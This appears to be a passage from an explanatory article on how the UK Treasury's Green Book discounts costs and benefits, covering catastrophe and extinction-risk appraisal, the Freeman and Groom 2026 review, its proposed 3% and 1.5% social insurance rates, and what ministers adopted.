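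Officials must also put a monetary value on the losses, and the range of defensible values is wide. When Shulman and Thornley value each year of healthy life at $100,000, instead of each life saved at $7 million, the present value of their package's benefits falls from $646 billion to about $412 billion, just above its cost. At $50,000, a threshold that US health researchers often cite, the package as a whole would fail, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of its parts would still pass. British officials face a similar choice, because the body that assesses treatments for the NHS has used a threshold of £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life.

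These prices are also based on small risks that people face individually. How much someone would pay for a safer car is little guide to the value of keeping courts, farms and hospitals working after half the population had died. An appraisal that multiplies deaths by a standard value leaves this out, even with a lower discount rate.

Even at a lower rate, the appraisal would also leave out the people who would never be born if humanity died out. Shulman and Thornley use the example of refuges, shelters that would let a small group survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge might save very few of the people alive today, so it would probably fail an ordinary appraisal even without discounting. They suggest funding refuges according to how much citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the long-term future. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. This respects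 voters, but it makes the protection of future people depend on the generosity of those alive today.

Ministers may still refuse to pay for a programme that passes every test. Letwin told the House of Lords committee that no minister for resilience could persuade a Chancellor to spend more on "something that is not happening" at the expense of something that is. The early programme in the example is worth about £2.3 billion over a five-year parliament at 3.5%, more than twice its cost. But there is a 95% chance that no disaster would have happened in those five years without it, and it prevents one in only about one parliament in 200. The minister who approves it will therefore almost certainly have no prevented disaster to justify the spending.

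The lack of political reward could also explain why the US spends so little on disaster-prevention measures that seem to pass a cost-benefit test at a 7% discount rate. Shulman and Thornley say that people find such disasters hard to imagine, and that campaigners put in the effort of pressing for a safer world while everyone shares the benefit. They hope the campaigning will be done by longtermists, who care enough about the result to make that effort.

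A lower rate might put some prevention at a disadvantage. It raises the value of everything with distant benefits, including railways and reservoirs, while the total budget may stay the same. Setting δ to zero on the old schedule adds about 7% to the value of the 30-year programme, but about 11% to that of a railway with steady benefits over 60 years. If the two were competing for the last £1 billion, the change would help the railway more. The spending target proposed by the House of Lords committee would protect prevention from that competition, although officials would still need estimates of risk and damage to set its size.

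## What did the Treasury change in 2026?

The Treasury cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% and promised to review it every five years. The economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom had recommended both changes in an independent review. They also recommended a 1.5% rate for projects such as pandemic preparedness, lower rates for distant years, and an end to the second calculation without pure time preference (δ).

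When the Treasury reviewed the whole Green Book in 2025, several stakeholders raised concerns about discounting, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (2026). CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026) describes the aim of the discount rate review as a fair appraisal of "transformational" projects, such as large climate investments, whose benefits may take decades to arrive, and catastrophes were not the main reason for the review.

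James Murray, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, appointed Freeman and Groom in December 2025. They surveyed stakeholders, consulted panels of academics and re-estimated the models behind the rate. HM Treasury gave them full authority over their report but kept the right to reject its recommendations. They delivered their findings on 30 June 2026.

### How the new rate adds up to 3%

Freeman and Groom divide the rate into a risk-free part, for benefits that are certain to arrive, and a premium for risk. They calculate the risk-free part like this:

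δ + μg + R = 0.5% + (1.25 × 1.5%) − 0.5% = 1.875%

They set it at 2% after comparing the result with other evidence, then add a premium of 1% to reach 3%.

R is a new term for rare disasters, including deep recessions. Such disasters could make people much poorer in future, which is a reason to save more now, so R lowers the discount rate. Freeman and Groom also cut expected growth (g) from 2% to 1.5%, which is close to the average of the past 50 years and to official long-term forecasts. They raise μ, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer, from 1 to 1.25. The new value reflects newer UK estimates and lets the Treasury use the same number to compare rich and poor people today and to compare generations.

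They leave δ at 0.5%, citing the best available evidence and expert opinion, but acknowledge that good estimates of society's preferences are scarce. They also note that some accounts of welfare require a δ of zero, and they leave questions of fairness for separate discussion. The longtermist objection to δ therefore still applies to the new rate.

The rare-disaster term, R, accounts for four-fifths of the cut in the calculated risk-free rate, which falls from 2.5% to 1.875%. The wealth effect falls only from 2% to 1.875%, because lower consumption growth (g) is nearly offset by a higher elasticity of marginal utility (μ). Without R, the new parameters would give a headline rate of 3.375%.

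But the choice of 2% for the risk-free part depends on more than R. In June 2026, inflation-adjusted yields on UK government bonds were between 1.7% and 2.2% for terms of 10 to 40 years. Freeman and Groom's survey and much of the international guidance also supported a figure near 2%. This outside evidence matters because the formula alone can give anything from 0% to 3.1% across the plausible ranges of its inputs.

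In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, one consultant contrasts the new 3% rate with a five-year government bond yield of around 5%. These rates are not directly comparable, because an ordinary bond yield includes compensation for inflation and the Green Book rate does not.

For a typical project, the cut is useful but modest. At the rates Freeman and Groom recommend, the break-even point for the £1 million flood barrier in the earlier example is a flood between years 38 and 39, about six years later than before. If the flood comes in year 50, the benefit is worth £0.75 million instead of £0.59 million, which is still less than the barrier costs.

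### Disasters can lower the rate or raise it

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster will halve everyone's consumption next year. With μ at 1.25, a pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Before allowing for growth or δ, a promise of £100 next year is a 99% chance of £100 plus a 1% chance of something worth about £240, so its expected value is about £101.40. The risk of disaster therefore lowers that year's discount rate by about 1.4 percentage points.

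If the disaster would instead kill everyone, the £100 has a 1% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value is £99 and the discount rate is about one percentage point higher. The first disaster lowers the rate, despite being equally likely, because it leaves survivors who need the money.

R allows for the first kind of disaster. In this simple model, a yearly chance of about 1 in 275 that consumption halves permanently would account for the whole −0.5% adjustment. Stern's 0.1% for the end of human society allows for the second kind. The new formula has no separate term for this risk, but adding Stern's figure would raise the headline rate only to 3.1%.

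### The same 1% with a new meaning

Freeman and Groom keep L at 1%, but with what they call "a very different conceptual justification". They say the old L combined existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They now use R and the risk premium to allow for disasters, and tell appraisers to account for obsolescence when estimating a project's benefits. They leave individual mortality out of the rate.

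The new L is a premium for projects that deliver the most benefit when the country is doing well. A railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom than in a depression, so much of its benefit comes when an extra pound matters less to people. A project with the same average benefit that didn't depend on the state of the economy would be worth more.

Some economists think governments should ignore this risk. The Arrow–Lind theorem holds that a government with enough different projects can leave their risks out of the calculation. Freeman and Groom say that recent evidence makes the theorem hard to support. Having many projects protects the Treasury if one railway attracts few passengers, but not if a depression reduces passenger numbers on every railway.

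The size of the premium is less certain than the case for having one. Models based on social welfare support about 0.5%, largely because of rare disasters. Freeman and Groom's survey suggests a figure closer to 1%, and they estimate 1.9% from the returns that private investors demand. With the risk-free part at 2%, these estimates would give a headline rate between 2.5% and 3.9%. The 1% premium is a compromise, but the evidence for it, unlike the old mortality figures, concerns the risk that L now represents.

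Rare disasters therefore affect an ordinary project's rate in two ways. They lower the risk-free part by 0.5 percentage points, but they account for most of the 0.5% premium in the welfare models, because a disaster would also reduce the project's benefits. These effects roughly cancel out. For a project that is most useful in a disaster, however, both effects lower the rate.

### A 1.5% rate for social insurance projects

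Freeman and Groom call such projects social insurance and recommend a risk premium of −0.5% for them, which gives a rate of 1.5% for the first 30 years. Their examples are pandemic preparedness, measures against the largest terrorist attacks, and investments that protect society in a war. The separate premium answers much of the longtermist complaint about applying the old L to disaster prevention, since a pandemic programme would no longer have the same premium as a road bypass.

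To use the lower rate, a department would have to persuade the Treasury that its project had "significant social insurance properties", which Freeman and Groom expect to happen only in exceptional cases. Their summary report sets no numerical threshold. An ordinary flood barrier would probably not qualify, because a local flood does not put the whole country into decline.

A single rate also cannot fit every disaster. With Freeman and Groom's values for δ, μ and growth, the average person in year 30 should be about 56% richer than today. If a pandemic then leaves consumption 10% below that level, £100 of benefit has a present value of £56. If a collapse leaves it at half of today's level, the same £100 is worth £205. The social insurance rate gives £64 in both cases, which is about right for a disaster that leaves people a fifth poorer than expected. It slightly overvalues the pandemic programme,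 but values supplies that people will use only after a collapse at less than a third of what they are worth.

The lower rate would also make less difference to the value of saving lives, because the old Green Book already discounted effects on health and life at 1.5%. Over the first 30 years, it would therefore raise the estimated value of a pandemic programme mainly by giving more weight to the economic damage the programme prevents.

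Freeman and Groom would abolish that separate health rate. Officials would convert health benefits into pounds, let the value of health rise over time, and discount the result at the standard rate. If the value of health rises by 2% a year, a standard rate of 3.5% gives almost the same result as the old health rate. With the new standard rate of 3%, a health benefit in year 30 is worth about 17% more than under the old health rate.

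Combining this method with the social insurance rate could introduce conflicting assumptions. If the value of a life rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 1.5%, a life saved in year 30 counts for about 16% more than a life saved today. But the value of a life rises because people are expected to be richer, while the lower discount rate assumes that disaster has made them poorer. An official should not make both assumptions about the same deaths. Freeman and Groom do not discuss this problem in their summary.

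### What £1 in 100 years is worth

Freeman and Groom recommend lower rates for later years on both schedules:

| Years | Old standard schedule | Proposed standard schedule | Proposed social insurance schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £1 in year 100 | 5p | 8p | 34p |

The proposed schedule bases the decline in the discount rate on UK consumption between 1830 and 2025 instead of US interest rates. Ordinary fluctuations in consumption were too small and short-lived to justify much of a decline. The main justification is uncertainty about whether growth will settle at a permanently lower level. Many survey respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. The proposed rates therefore fall by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years, compared with a full point on the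 old schedule.

The proposed standard schedule gives almost the same results as the old schedule without δ. The present value of £100 in year 100 is £7.78 under the proposed schedule and £7.74 under the old one without δ. In *Future Proof*, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther had asked the Treasury to set δ to zero. The proposal would have nearly the same effect on present values while leaving δ at 0.5%.

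That is enough to change some decisions. In the earlier waste store example, the repair brings benefits of £0.5 billion a year in years 76 to 125. Under the proposed standard schedule, these benefits are worth £2.0 billion, up from £1.3 billion, so a £1.5 billion repair would now pass.

The social insurance schedule values a £1 benefit in year 100 at 34p, more than four times the proposed standard figure and nearly seven times the old one. Whether officials classify a project as social insurance could therefore matter far more than the cut in the headline rate.

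### Does social insurance include preventing extinction?

Freeman and Groom do not say in their summary whether a project that prevents human extinction would qualify as social insurance. They justify the lower rate by the high value of extra resources to a society that has become much poorer. This reasoning applies only to disasters with survivors, because after extinction no one would be left to receive those resources.

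A successful extinction-prevention programme also does most of its good in a world that has avoided disaster. People there may be as rich as the Treasury expects, so an extra pound is not especially valuable to them. The programme has saved their lives and the lives of anyone born later. There may be a strong case for valuing those lives highly, but it differs from the case for a negative risk premium.

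One programme could reduce both kinds of risk. Better vaccines, for example, might prevent both a pandemic that would kill 1% of the population and one that would kill everyone. An official could reasonably use the 1.5% rate for economic losses among survivors, but would need a separate estimate for extinction.

The summary mentions extinction once, in a discussion of environmental damage. There Freeman and Groom recommend a "real options" approach, which values keeping choices open until more is known. That might support delaying an irreversible step, but it does not include a way to value the people who would never be born.

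### Beyond 125 years

Freeman and Groom want officials to stop using standard discount rates after year 125, when small errors in the rate have very large effects, and carry out an explicit welfare analysis. This means estimating how a project would change people's wellbeing over time instead of multiplying each benefit by a factor from a table. They recommend the same approach for nuclear decommissioning and for the largest and most complex projects, some of which could change the growth rate assumed in the discount rate.

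Extinction risk probably fits best here in their framework, since extinction is as large and irreversible as a change can be. But Freeman and Groom do not settle in their summary whether people who may never exist should count, so two officials could follow the recommendation and reach opposite conclusions about the same programme.

For shorter periods, they want only one discount rate for each combination of date and risk, and would drop the second calculation, which sets δ to zero. They argue that a present value should represent the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. For projects that affect several generations, officials would instead show the undiscounted costs and benefits in each period, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

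The undiscounted figures would show ministers when people gain and lose, which a second present value does not. But ministers would no longer see how much of the result depends on δ. Cutting every rate in the proposed standard schedule by half a percentage point raises the present value of £1 in year 100 from 8p to about 13p. For a project near break-even, that difference is worth reporting even if the Treasury has good reasons to prefer the lower figure.

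### How outside groups responded

In a submission made before Freeman and Groom reported, CETEx recommended keeping a discount rate based on social welfare instead of returning to one based on opportunity cost. Freeman and Groom agreed, although they gave market returns some weight as a check. They think people often exaggerate the gap between the two approaches, especially now that government bond yields are close to their own risk-free rate.

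The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the UK professional body for actuaries, set up a working group in 2025 in response to the review. The IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* asks whether tools designed for incremental decisions are good enough for projects meant to bring fundamental change. The same doubt applies to the social insurance rate, because an economic collapse is not an incremental change. A scenario in which consumption halves would show a minister why a stockpile could be worth £205 rather than £64 for each £100 of benefit, without requiring a new discount rate for every disaster.

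### What the Treasury adopted

Chancellor John Healey adopted the 3% rate in September 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Wider societal impact ‘is the reason we became academics’* (2026), and confirmed it in the Budget on 28 October. EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) reports that the Treasury published its 19-page formal response the same day. The Treasury updated *The Green Book* that day to reflect "changes to the approach to discounting".

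According to the University of York (2026), ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, leaving three that they did not accept. The university also confirms the 3% headline rate and the reviews every five years, and mentions other amendments to the discount rate.

It is unconfirmed whether the Treasury adopted the 1.5% social insurance rate, the new rates for years 31 to 125, or the end of the calculation with δ at zero. Ministers may have accepted any of these recommendations only in part or not at all, and the totals do not show which. Until the formal response or the October guidance confirms them, the 8p and 34p in the table are Freeman and Groom's proposals, not established Treasury policy.

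The date from which every department must use the new rate is also unconfirmed. On 5 November, a week after the Budget, the page for the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), which gives the standard values for transport appraisals, still listed the discount rate changes as forthcoming, so transport officials appear to have been still waiting to switch.
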